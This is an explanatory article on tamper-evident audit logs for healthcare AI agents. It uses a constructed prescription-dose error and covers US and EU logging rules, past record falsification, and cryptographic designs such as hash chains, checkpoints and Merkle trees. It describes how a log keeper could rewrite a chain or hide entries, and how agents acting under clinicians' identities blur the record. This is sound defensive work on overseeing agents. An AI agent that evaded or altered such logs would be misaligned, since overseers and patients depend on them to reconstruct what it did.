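# Tamper-Evident Audit Trails for AI Agents in Healthcare and Their Link to Human Approval

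## What gets recorded when an AI agent acts in a clinic

An audit trail, or audit log, is a time-ordered record of who or what did which action, to which data, when and with what result. Hospitals and clinics have kept audit trails for many years, mainly to find out which staff member opened or changed a patient's record. AI agents now also change records, renew prescriptions and file requests with insurers, often after a clinician has clicked a button to allow it. Anyone who later relies on the trail therefore needs to know whether someone has altered it and which human approval permitted each action. Engineers call a trail tamper-evident if an inspector can detect later changes to it, even though the trail does not prevent them.

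### Agents and decision support

An AI agent is a program in which a model, now usually a large language model, pursues a goal over several steps by calling other software, known as tools. A tool might search a patient's chart, look up free appointments or place an order. Each call includes the exact details of the request, such as the patient, drug and dose, which are called its arguments. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe the process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task, stops or hands the task to a person. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a text-generating assistant might draft the scheduling message, while an agent could identify the patient, check the required information, make contact, offer appointment times, book one and send the preparation instructions. Staff would not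 need to take part unless the agent escalated the case.

In clinical decision support, the older arrangement, software produces an alert, a risk score or a suggested treatment, and a clinician decides what to do. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, treat the difference between recommending and executing as critical, and they note that current clinical agents mostly gather information and prepare work while clinicians make the final decision. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 healthcare professionals in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants also distinguished AI that assists a decision from AI that organizes and carries out work. They were largely describing what they expected, so the interviews are better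 evidence of how clinicians think about agents than of what agents do. Still, one theme from the interviews, "delegating action without delegating responsibility", is a fair description of the difficulty of letting agents carry out work.

People use the word "agent" loosely. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) objects that tightly constrained systems, which depend on human oversight, are often presented as independent agents. Roberts and Kowalczyk, however, count a narrowly bounded system as an agent as long as it executes steps toward a goal.

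For record-keeping, how much autonomy an agent has matters less than how long after human involvement it acts. With decision support, the clinician's order is the action, and one log entry under her login can cover it. An agent may act minutes after a human was last involved, after taking several other steps that nobody watched. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) classes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, separate from the agent's own capabilities, so somebody has to build the approval step and decide what it records.

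### One renewal and the four records it leaves

In this constructed example, a clinic uses a vendor's agent to handle prescription renewals. A patient who takes lisinopril 10 mg, a common blood-pressure drug, asks to renew it. The agent looks up the patient's medication list in the clinic's electronic health record (EHR), the main patient record system, which keeps its own audit log. The agent prepares the renewal and shows it to a physician on an approval screen in the vendor's product. She approves it at 10:02. The agent calls the clinic's ordering interface, and at 10:05 the pharmacy receives an order for lisinopril 20 mg. Lisinopril comes in both strengths, so the pharmacist has no obvious reason to phone the clinic, and the patient goes home with double the usual dose.

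Four records of this renewal now exist.

| Record | Who writes it | What it would ordinarily contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The vendor, which runs the agent | The patient's request, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the times |
| Approval record | The vendor's approval screen (in other clinics, the EHR) | The physician's identity, the time 10:02, a request number, and perhaps the details on her screen |
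| EHR audit log | The clinic's EHR | The account that placed the order, the patient, the type of action and the time |
| Pharmacy record | The pharmacy's own system | The order as it arrived at 10:05, for 20 mg, and what the pharmacist dispensed |

Several explanations fit the facts. The agent may have shown the physician 10 mg and then sent 20 mg. The screen may have shown 20 mg, and the physician, expecting a routine renewal, approved it without noticing. Or the agent may have sent 10 mg correctly, and a fault in the ordering interface picked the wrong product from a list. In principle, an investigator can tell these apart by comparing the records. If the approval record shows 10 mg and the agent's tool call shows 20 mg, the agent is the likely source of the error. If both show 20 mg, the likely sources are the approval screen and the physician's review. If the tool call shows 10 mg and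 the pharmacy's copy shows 20 mg, the error arose somewhere between them.

The comparison works only if the entries are unchanged since the systems wrote them that morning. The vendor's staff run the server that holds the agent log, so they may be able to alter it, and they may hear of the complaint before anyone at the clinic asks for the log. The clinic's administrators are in a similar position with the EHR. Integrity means that a log's entries have not changed since they were written, and completeness means that the log includes every action it should. A log can pass an integrity test and still lack the one entry that matters if the software never wrote it.

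Even if nobody tampered with the records, it may still be unclear whether a person approved this dose. An approval record that contains only a name, a time and "renewal approved" is consistent with every account above. It is evidence that the physician approved something at 10:02, but the investigator has to work out from other records what that was.

Another question is who must explain the error to the patient and, if necessary, to a regulator. The clinic treats the patient, and the physician's name is on the approval. The vendor built the agent and holds the log of its tool calls. The pharmacy dispensed what it received. None of them holds all four records, and each has some reason to blame another.

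Existing logs give an investigator limited help with this. Roberts and Kowalczyk, who both work for health software companies and wrote for the EHR makers' trade association, point out that nearly every certified EHR product already has audit logging, with well-established standards for its content. But an entry usually covers a single event, showing who accessed which record and when. For the renewal, that might be one line at 10:05. They argue that the log has to capture the sequence of an agent's steps, because the steps happen too fast for anyone to watch and the log is then the only practical means of supervision. The sequence would include the medication list the agent retrieved, the request it displayed, the approval and the order, arranged chronologically and with a way to match them up.

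### Technical and legal terms

Most proposals for making such records trustworthy use two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. If the clinic keeps the hash of an order for 10 mg and somebody later edits the stored order to 20 mg, the hash of the edited order will not match the one the clinic kept. A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign exactly those data, but not who used it.

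The legal terms come from US health privacy law, mainly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A covered entity is a health plan, a clearinghouse that processes health claims, or a care provider that sends health information electronically in standard transactions such as billing. A business associate is an outside person or company that handles identifiable health information on a covered entity's behalf. In the example, the clinic and the pharmacy are covered entities, and the vendor is a business associate of the clinic. HIPAA requires all three to keep logs.

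In the EU AI Act, the "provider" is the vendor, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The clinic is the "deployer". In American usage a provider is a doctor or a hospital, so American readers could take a sentence such as "the provider must keep the logs" to mean that the duty falls on the clinic instead of the vendor. "Vendor" and "care provider" are safer terms for the two.

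### How many health systems use agents, and under whose accounts

Figures on adoption come mostly from vendors. Imprivata, which sells software that controls who can log in to hospital systems, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Imprivata released the results in September 2026 as *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% of the organizations had agents in live use, 44% were running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21% planned to deploy agents within twelve months. The survey also put agents in 33% of clinical workflows and 37% of operational ones, and projected that these shares would rise to 41% and 46% over the following 12 to 18 months.

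I would be wary of the workflow numbers.

TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) makes clear that these figures are respondents' estimates. A third of all clinical workflows is a surprisingly large share if only 28% of organizations have agents in live use, though respondents may have counted pilots or defined "agent" broadly. A survey by the consultancy Deloitte put adoption higher, at 61%, but included organizations that had only secured a budget.

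The figure that made headlines was the 72% of respondents who said that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, omits "at least occasionally", which makes the finding sound much stronger. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, notes that the figure does not mean that 72% of deployments lack approval, or that every unapproved tool is an agent. Brinsa also notes that the report describes its respondents by type of organization, bed count and seniority, but omits the fieldwork dates, recruitment method, response rate, weighting and questionnaire. The sponsor, Imprivata, has a stake in the result because it had introduced a product for governing healthcare agents that March (Imprivata, 2026). The survey is reasonable evidence that agents are past the experimental stage in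 a fair number of US health systems, but weak evidence for any exact percentage.

Even if the 72% figure is only roughly right, it matters for audit trails, because an IT department that does not know about an agent has probably not arranged to receive its log. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) describes a related problem in health systems that have begun to use agents for documentation and early-warning monitoring: as agents spread across departments and vendors, accountability becomes unclear and permissions to use tools outlast their original purpose.

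Ardic finds that most of the evidence on how well the agents perform consists of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite a test of agents on long administrative workflows, including prior authorization (an insurer's advance consent to pay for a treatment). The agents completed the whole task only a fraction of the time, and did even worse when they had to repeat it. Clinics should therefore plan for errors like the lisinopril one.

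The survey also covered the accounts that agents use, which directly affect what the EHR audit log contains. Brinsa reports that 35% of the organizations run agents in clinical workflows under delegated clinical identity, meaning the agent uses a clinician's identity and permissions. Another 46% mix delegated identity with service accounts, which are logins that belong to software rather than to a person. Only 16% rely on service accounts alone. So in 81% of the organizations, at least some agents act under a clinician's identity.

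Software can keep acting on a person's authority after that person has left an organization, as an incident in Ontario shows. The software was a simple note-taker, not a full agent. Brinsa recounts that in September 2024 it joined a hospital's virtual meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary and transcript to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

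Delegated identity can take two forms in a log. In the simpler one, the agent presents the clinician's own access token, a digital pass that stands in for a login, and the receiving system logs only the clinician. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, calls this impersonation. In the other, the token identifies both the person who delegated the task and the software carrying it out. An internet standard, RFC 8693, has defined such tokens since January 2020, but Darinor says, without giving figures, that most agent systems still do not use them. If the clinic in the example uses the simpler form, its EHR audit log for 10:05 shows the physician's name beside an order for 20 mg, just as it would if she had typed the order herself. An approval that rests on the same login leaves the same doubt about whether she or the agent gave it.

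## The case for logs that the operator keeps and protects

To find out why the patient went home with lisinopril 20 mg, an investigator would normally start by asking the vendor and the clinic for their logs. Under the established approach to audit trails in healthcare, whoever runs a system keeps its log, restricts access to it, and is legally responsible if it is missing or false. The organization that runs an AI agent is its operator, which in this example is the vendor.

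Having the operator keep the log is cheap. An EHR already writes an audit log during ordinary work, the hospital's privacy staff know how to search it, and the main expense of keeping more of it is storage. A second copy held elsewhere would need its own contract and security. It would also expose more patient information, and even a single entry can be sensitive if it shows that a named patient renewed an HIV drug. Courts are also used to records kept this way. Under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US court can admit a record that an organization made at the time of the event as part of its regular business, unless the other side shows that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

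Defenders also point to the penalties for falsification. Under 18 USC 1519, anyone who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. An engineer at the vendor might want to change 20 mg to 10 mg in the agent log to make the clinic's ordering interface look at fault. The engineer would risk prison to spare the company what would probably be a settlement. An organization can also make it hard for one person to make the edit alone. In 2018 guidance on drug manufacturing records, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that the administrators who can change a system's files and settings be independent of the people responsible for its content. Falsifying an entry would then take two people, either of whom might report the other.

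How much protection this gives depends on what the law demands of the log and on whether anyone would notice the edit.

### HIPAA and the FDA's audit-trail rule

The HIPAA Security Rule covers audit controls in one sentence, 45 CFR 164.312(b), which requires covered entities and business associates to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The rule does not list the events to record or the fields in an entry, and it has no separate requirement to protect the log. Another provision, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), requires organizations to review their logs regularly.

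The integrity standard, 164.312(c), requires policies that protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction. It covers a log only to the extent that the log contains such information, as an entry naming the patient and the drug probably does. The standard also calls for an electronic way to confirm that nobody has altered the information, but this part is "addressable," which means an organization that finds it unreasonable in its circumstances can document why and use an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists. A vendor could therefore comply with HIPAA while keeping an agent log that its own administrators could edit without leaving a trace.

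HHS, the US health department, has enforced the duty to review logs. Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 after someone used a former employee's login to open patient records every day for a year, affecting 80,000 people. According to HHS, the organization had not regularly reviewed its activity records, even though its own risk assessments had identified the problem years before. The case supports the view that operators are responsible for their logs, though it involved unreviewed logs rather than altered ones.

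In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule that would make nearly all of the addressable measures mandatory and replace the sentence on audit controls with a fuller standard for audit trails and system logs. The EHR Association, which represents EHR makers, objected that parts of the proposal would hold organizations to the standards of "authoritative sources" without naming any. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) reports that HHS has taken the final rule off its current regulatory agenda and delayed it until at least July 2027. Agents now being introduced in clinics are therefore still subject to the existing rule.

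The FDA's rule on electronic records is stricter about the log itself. Under 21 CFR 11.10(e), a company must use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when an operator (here, the person at the keyboard) creates, modifies or deletes a record, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. The rule covers electronic submissions to the agency and records that FDA regulations require, such as a drug maker's batch tests or a clinical trial's case reports. It doesn't cover an ordinary prescription renewal. The FDA said in 2018 guidance that it did not intend to assess EHR systems against these requirements, even when hospital records feed into a clinical trial. Part 11 also has rules on electronic signatures, which matter more for approvals.

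### The certification test for tamper-resistance

Only one of the US rules expressly requires a log that can reveal alteration, and it applies to software. The rule, 45 CFR 170.315(d)(2), is a criterion in the program through which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies EHR products. Certification is voluntary for developers, but doctors and hospitals need certified products to do well in certain Medicare programs, so most large EHRs have it. According to ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025), if a product lets anyone switch off the log, only a limited set of users may have that ability. The product must be unable to change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log.

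The criterion suits AI agents fairly well despite its age. ONC's guide for developers, *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, explains that a "user" can be a software program or service that interacts directly with the certified product. An agent that logs in under its own service account can therefore be identified in the log. For software that only passes messages between care providers, the guide says the log is meant to allow a forensic reconstruction of events after a security incident.

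The criterion has two limits that matter in the lisinopril case. First, because of the words "by the technology," it prevents the EHR program from overwriting its own log but offers only detection against a database administrator who bypasses the program. It doesn't specify how detection should work or who should check. Second, certification tests the clinic's EHR, while the vendor's agent log and approval screen are usually separate software that nobody has certified. So the EHR that holds the 10:05 entry must be able to detect tampering, but that requirement doesn't cover the system that holds the more informative record of what the agent showed the physician.

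### How the criterion nearly disappeared

In December 2025 the office proposed to drop the criterion. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, including all 13 in the privacy and security group. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists tamper-resistance, audit reports and the auditing of actions on health information among those 13, all to be removed as soon as a final rule took effect.

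Several of the agency's reasons were criticisms of its own established approach. ASTP/ONC argued that certified software alone cannot make a large organization compliant with HIPAA, since the EHR is one system among many. Medicare's programs required care providers to have the certified security functions, but not to use them. Certification was no defense to a HIPAA charge and had not counted as a mitigating factor in setting penalties. Developers had also tended to build audit functions into their own products instead of connecting to outside ones, which frustrated hospitals that wanted a single third-party audit log across all their systems. Many people also believed that certification tested security far more deeply than it did.

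Even so, the agency asked for comment on an alternative that would remove the other privacy and security requirements but keep the three on auditing, because these could help identify fraud and support civil and criminal investigations. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) supported the general aim of reducing burden but warned in its February comment that removing privacy and security criteria could introduce unintended risks.

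The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it removes 14 criteria, revises seven, leaves 39 intact and preserves the "foundational" privacy and security requirements. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that all 13 privacy and security criteria stayed. The figures are at least consistent with this, since 21 of the 34 proposed removals concerned other subjects and the agency made only 14. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*, with some provisions following on January 1, 2027.

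The agency's reported reasons for the retreat come second-hand from Gayed's investor newsletter, which was recommending a stock because of the rule. Most commenters opposed the removal. Care providers feared that they would have to check for themselves whether a product had these functions, and that developers would drop the functions to save money. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to demand them in a contract. If that account is right, it qualifies the case for operator-kept logs, because many of the organizations that keep the logs said, in effect, that they could not verify the software without an outside body to test it.

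### The European rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk AI system to build it so that it can automatically record events over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the vendor's monitoring of the product after sale and the care provider's monitoring of it in use. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the care provider to keep those under its own control.

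This division is clearer than HIPAA's, but it depends on the contract and the technical set-up. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor controls nearly everything. The articles also do not require a log that reveals alteration. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires resistance to "unauthorised third parties", which would not naturally describe the vendor's own administrators.

The articles also do not cover every clinical agent. Software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, or if it performs a listed function such as emergency triage or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. An agent that recommends a dose could well be such a device, but one that books colonoscopies probably is not, even though a wrong booking can delay a diagnosis.

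None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed functions and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. It is less certain whether devices will then come directly under Articles 12, 19 and 26. The 2024 text puts device law in Section A of the Act's first annex, to which those articles apply directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law. The Act's requirements would then reach devices only through later measures under device law.

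Under the European Health Data Space regulation, (EU) 2025/327, every EHR system sold in the EU will need a standard logging component that records who accessed which patient's data, when, which categories of data they opened, and where the data came from. The requirement starts in March 2029 for systems that handle patient summaries and electronic prescriptions, and in March 2031 for those that handle images, test results and discharge reports. The component is mainly meant to let patients see who has looked at their records. It would record that a person or account had opened the lisinopril patient's medication list, but it would not have to record what the agent then displayed for approval.

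Technical standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves general. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, was circulated as a draft international standard in 2025. The European text, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is also a draft. A European standard gives vendors a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal, so for now each vendor must decide what an adequate log contains.

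### How long the log must last

| Rule | What the organization must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.316(b) | Required documentation (whether this includes raw logs is disputed) | Six years |
| FDA, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | The audit trail of a record that FDA rules require | As long as the record itself |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs under the vendor's or care provider's control | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
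| European Health Data Space, Article 9 | Information for patients on who accessed their data | Three years from each access |

HIPAA requires organizations to keep for six years a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires them to document, but whether this includes audit logs is disputed. On the broad reading, the rule requires systems to record activity and the log is that record, so organizations must keep it for six years. On the narrow reading, the duty covers policies, risk assessments and the reports of log reviews, because the audit sentence requires a mechanism that records activity and does not mention documentation. The narrow reading fits the words somewhat better, but relying on it is risky. HHS can bring a penalty case up to six years after a violation, and an organization that has deleted its logs after one year will have little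 evidence to defend itself with.

The European minimum retention period is short for medical errors. The lisinopril patient may faint and fall within days, but if the family starts asking questions eight months later, the vendor may have lawfully deleted the agent log, unless the drug's risks or another law called for a longer period. Vendors also have a reason to stay near the minimum, because a detailed agent log, with every retrieved document and tool call, takes up much more space than a line in an EHR audit log.

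### When the people who kept the records altered them

Drug manufacturing offers the best evidence on this, because FDA inspectors regularly examine the audit trails. In a December 2015 warning letter to Zhejiang Hisun, a Chinese drug maker, the agency described a laboratory instrument whose audit trail had been off for about two days in February 2014. Someone with the right permissions had turned off the trail, which the rules required, and the company had no adequate record of some 80 test injections from that time.

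Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, falsified results on a larger scale. In 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Ranbaxy had told the FDA that it tested the stability of its drugs at set intervals over many months, but it ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and sometimes ran several tests meant to be months apart on the same day or within a few days. Records of research on patients and volunteers can be falsified too. After French inspectors visited a site in Hyderabad run by the contract research company GVK Biosciences, the European Medicines Agency concluded that staff had manipulated heart tracings in drug trials over at least five years. In January 2015 the agency recommended suspending around 700 medicines whose approval relied on studies from the site.

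There is less evidence from ordinary care, partly because fewer people check. One well-documented case is from the veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, where staff kept official waiting times artificially low. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the official waiting list. The inspector general also found that the scheduling software's audit controls had not been on, which limited investigators' ability to determine whether anyone had maliciously changed the data. Phoenix is a more troubling kind of case for the established approach because the missing log made it impossible to settle one of the main allegations.

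Hospitals have often had the power to do the same with their EHRs. In 2013 the inspector general of HHS published a survey of hospitals that had received federal money to adopt EHRs. Nearly all had the recommended audit functions, yet nearly half reported that they could delete their audit logs. The ability to delete a log is weak evidence that anybody did so, and the certification criteria have become stricter since. But the survey does show how much the system relied on hospitals choosing not to delete their logs. Software makers can also be at fault. In 2017 the EHR vendor eClinicalWorks settled claims that included failures in its audit log.

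### The reply that these people were caught

Supporters of operator-kept logs can answer that investigators found out about all of these cases and that some of the companies paid heavily. Their strongest example is the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Shipman had added false entries to patients' computer records to make their deaths look natural. After Winifred Mellor died, he added a history of chest pain to her record and dated it to the previous year. The computer at his own practice kept an ordinary log that stored the true time of each entry, apparently without his knowledge. The police questioned him about those times, and the log helped to convict him.

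The audit trail worked in Shipman's case because he did not know about it. The engineers who run an agent's log know where it is and how it works, so the vendor cannot rely on their being unaware of it. In the other cases, detection came from outside the organization's own controls. A former Ranbaxy executive, Dinesh Thakur, reported the company to the authorities. Inspectors with a legal right to enter the premises found the gap at Zhejiang Hisun and the manipulated heart tracings in Hyderabad. These cases are a poor guide to how often detection succeeds, because they include only alterations that someone noticed. The heart tracings were manipulated for five years, which suggests that detection can take a long time even in an industry that regulators inspect.

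Regulators inspect health information systems much less than drug plants. In its 2016–2017 round of HIPAA audits, HHS examined 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, out of the hundreds of thousands it regulates. In 2024, the department's inspector general found that the audits had covered only eight of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules and none of the technical safeguards, which include audit controls and integrity. Otherwise, HHS mostly looks at an organization's logs after a complaint or a reported breach. The vendor in the lisinopril case would therefore probably have time to edit the agent log before any regulator asked for it. The threat of 20 years in prison would deter many engineers from doing so, but for others the decision would depend on whether they thought anyone could detect the edit.

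## The case for logs that reveal alteration

An engineer who changes 20 mg to 10 mg in an ordinary log may leave no sign of the edit. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have designed logs in which a short calculation reveals such an edit. The clinic, a regulator or an expert for the patient's family could run that calculation. Supporters accept that the vendor will keep the agent's log, since the vendor runs the agent. They object that, with an ordinary log, everyone else has to trust the vendor that the entries are unchanged.

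A tamper-evident log also helps an honest vendor, because it can come much closer to proving that nobody edited the records than access controls and staff policies can. Those controls and policies only support an argument that editing was unlikely.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The simplest design is a hash chain. Whenever the software writes an entry, it computes a hash from that entry and the previous hash:

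hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. H is usually SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes regardless of input size. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed value for h₀, such as a string of zeros.

Suppose the agent showed the physician a 10 mg dose and then ordered 20 mg. Its log might hold four entries for the renewal. The four-character hashes below are illustrative; real ones are much longer.

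| Entry | Content | Hash stored in the log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, approval screen shows lisinopril 10 mg | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, physician approves | b904 | b904 |
| 3 | 10:05, agent orders lisinopril 20 mg (the engineer changes this to 10 mg) | 3fa8 | d26b |
| 4 | 10:05, ordering interface accepts the order | 51d7 | 0e93 |

After the edit, anyone who recomputes the chain gets d26b for entry 3, while the log still has 3fa8. If the engineer overwrites 3fa8 with d26b, entry 4 fails the same check, because the software computed entry 4's stored hash from 3fa8. Repairing entry 4 would break entry 5, and so on to the end of the log.

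Checking a log with hashes works only if every program writes the same entry in exactly the same bytes. "20 mg" and "20.0 mg" produce different hashes, as do two copies of an entry with the fields in a different order. Well-designed systems therefore specify a single byte format, because otherwise an unaltered log could fail the check.

### Why an outsider has to hold a checkpoint

The engineer can defeat the chain by recomputing all of it. A laptop can compute about a million short hashes a second, so rehashing even a year of a clinic's entries would take very little time. The new chain would be consistent, so nothing inside the log would distinguish it from the original. Signing each entry wouldn't help, because the vendor has the signing key and could sign the new versions.

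Someone else can catch the engineer's rewrite by keeping a copy of one hash. Suppose the vendor's software sends h₄, which is 51d7, to the clinic at 10:06 as a checkpoint, a hash that commits to the whole log up to that moment. The rewritten chain ends in 0e93. The engineer cannot adjust the false entries to produce 51d7, because nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash. To catch the change later, the clinic needs only the 32-byte checkpoint, not a copy of the log. If the vendor signs the checkpoint, it can't later claim that the clinic made it up.

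The checkpoint could equally go to an auditor or a regulator, or into a newspaper. Keeping it on a second server would do little good if the same engineer administers both. A mismatch shows that some entry before the checkpoint has changed, but it doesn't show which one or restore the original text. Earlier checkpoints can narrow down where the change occurred, and a backup may supply the text.

Somebody also has to check the log for alterations. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat the keeper of the log as completely untrusted and point out that it can alter any entry it knows nobody will check without being caught. Their design needs at least one honest auditor to regularly demand proof that the log is intact. For a clinic, the auditor could be a program that runs every night. That is much cheaper than an inspector's visit, but a small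 practice would still need someone to install the program and respond to its alarms.

### Forward integrity

A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it is sent. A machine that is often offline or rarely sends checkpoints also needs protection for the entries it writes between them. Bellare and Yee proposed such a protection, called forward integrity, in a 1997 technical report and developed the theory in a longer paper, Bellare and Yee (2001). A log has forward integrity if an intruder who takes over the machine and finds its current secret key still cannot alter earlier entries undetected.

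The best-known scheme comes from Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) and their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine first shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it computes a message authentication code, a value that only someone with the current key can produce. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key, so A₁ = H(A₀), A₂ = H(A₁) and so on. An intruder who arrives when the key is A₄ can compute A₅ but cannot reverse the hash function to get A₃. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every code.

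If the vendor's software erased each key on schedule, an engineer who heard about the complaint at three in the afternoon would be in the same position as an intruder, because the key that protected the 10:05 entry would be gone. But this protection depends on who holds A₀. If the trusted machine belongs to the vendor, the vendor can regenerate all the keys. If it belongs to the clinic, the clinic can forge entries too, and in a dispute each side could accuse the other. Later schemes use public-key signatures, which the clinic can check but not produce. Even then, a vendor that planned to cheat could have kept copies of the early keys from the start. Forward integrity therefore protects well against an outside intruder, or an employee who turns dishonest later, but only weakly against the vendor itself.

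Schneier and Kelsey wrote that nothing can protect entries written after an intruder has control of the machine, since it will then log whatever the intruder wants.

Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* identifies another gap in the earlier schemes. An intruder's most natural target is the last few entries before the break-in, which may record the break-in itself. The intruder could delete them, and the shorter log would still be valid. Ma and Tsudik address this with a single running signature that covers the entire log. The machine folds each new entry's signature into the running one and then discards the separate copy. An intruder finds only the combined signature and cannot remove the last entries' signatures from it.

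### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A hash chain is awkward when an investigator wants to check just one entry. To connect entry 3 to a checkpoint, the vendor has to supply data for every entry in between. A vendor might keep one log for several hundred clinics, and most of those entries would concern other clinics' patients.

A Merkle tree solves this by arranging the hashes in pairs. If the same four entries have hashes a, b, c and d, the software hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the root, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor sends the clinic the entry along with d and ab. The clinic hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, hashes ab with cd, and compares the result with the root it already holds. This is called an inclusion proof, and the clinic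 never sees the text of entries 1, 2 and 4.

Doubling the log adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so proving one entry in a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach found that their tree needed about 3 kilobytes to prove a randomly chosen event, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes.

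The tree also lets the clinic quickly check that the vendor has only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight during the day. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The vendor sends the clinic that combined hash as a consistency proof, and the clinic joins it to the morning's checkpoint and hashes the two. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Less convenient sizes take more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a formula for the maximum, which is 21 for a log of a million entries.

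Certificate Transparency is the largest use of these proofs. Web browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, but the companies that issue them sometimes give one to the wrong person. Certificate Transparency publishes certificates in append-only logs so that a site's owner can notice one that was wrongly issued. It has shown that the method works with billions of entries, although certificates, unlike prescriptions, are public.

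Crosby and Wallach added a way to label entries, for example as "important", and carry the labels up the tree, which would suit a medical log well. An auditor who asks for all the entries with a certain label can then verify that the list includes every entry the software logged and labeled correctly. The same labels let a vendor delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

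### Write-once storage and trusted timestamps

Vendors often offer write-once storage or trusted timestamps as though either were equivalent to a tamper-evident log. Each solves a different problem.

Write-once storage is meant to prevent changes. It originally relied on physical media, such as optical discs that a laser can burn only once. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptography can stop someone from deleting a log, and that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware or a paper printout. Many current products instead enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, so an insider with full privileges and access to the machines may be able to get around it. Someone could also replace a genuine disc with a newly written one, and nobody could tell unless an outsider held a checkpoint of the original. The two methods work well together because a checkpoint can be used to verify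 that the text preserved in write-once storage is the original.

A trusted timestamp is evidence that data existed at a particular time. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the vendor sends a hash of the data to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the data itself. If the vendor had obtained a timestamp for entry 3 at 10:05, it could prove that the entry existed by then. An engineer who rewrote the entry at three o'clock could not get a 10:05 timestamp for the new version. But a timestamp doesn't show that the entry is true or that it was the only version. A vendor could have two versions timestamped at 10:05, one for each dose, and later produce whichever suited it.

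### What a dishonest keeper can still do

Once the software has recorded an entry, a vendor with a well-built log can still cheat in two ways. It can discard everything after the last checkpoint or show different logs to different people.

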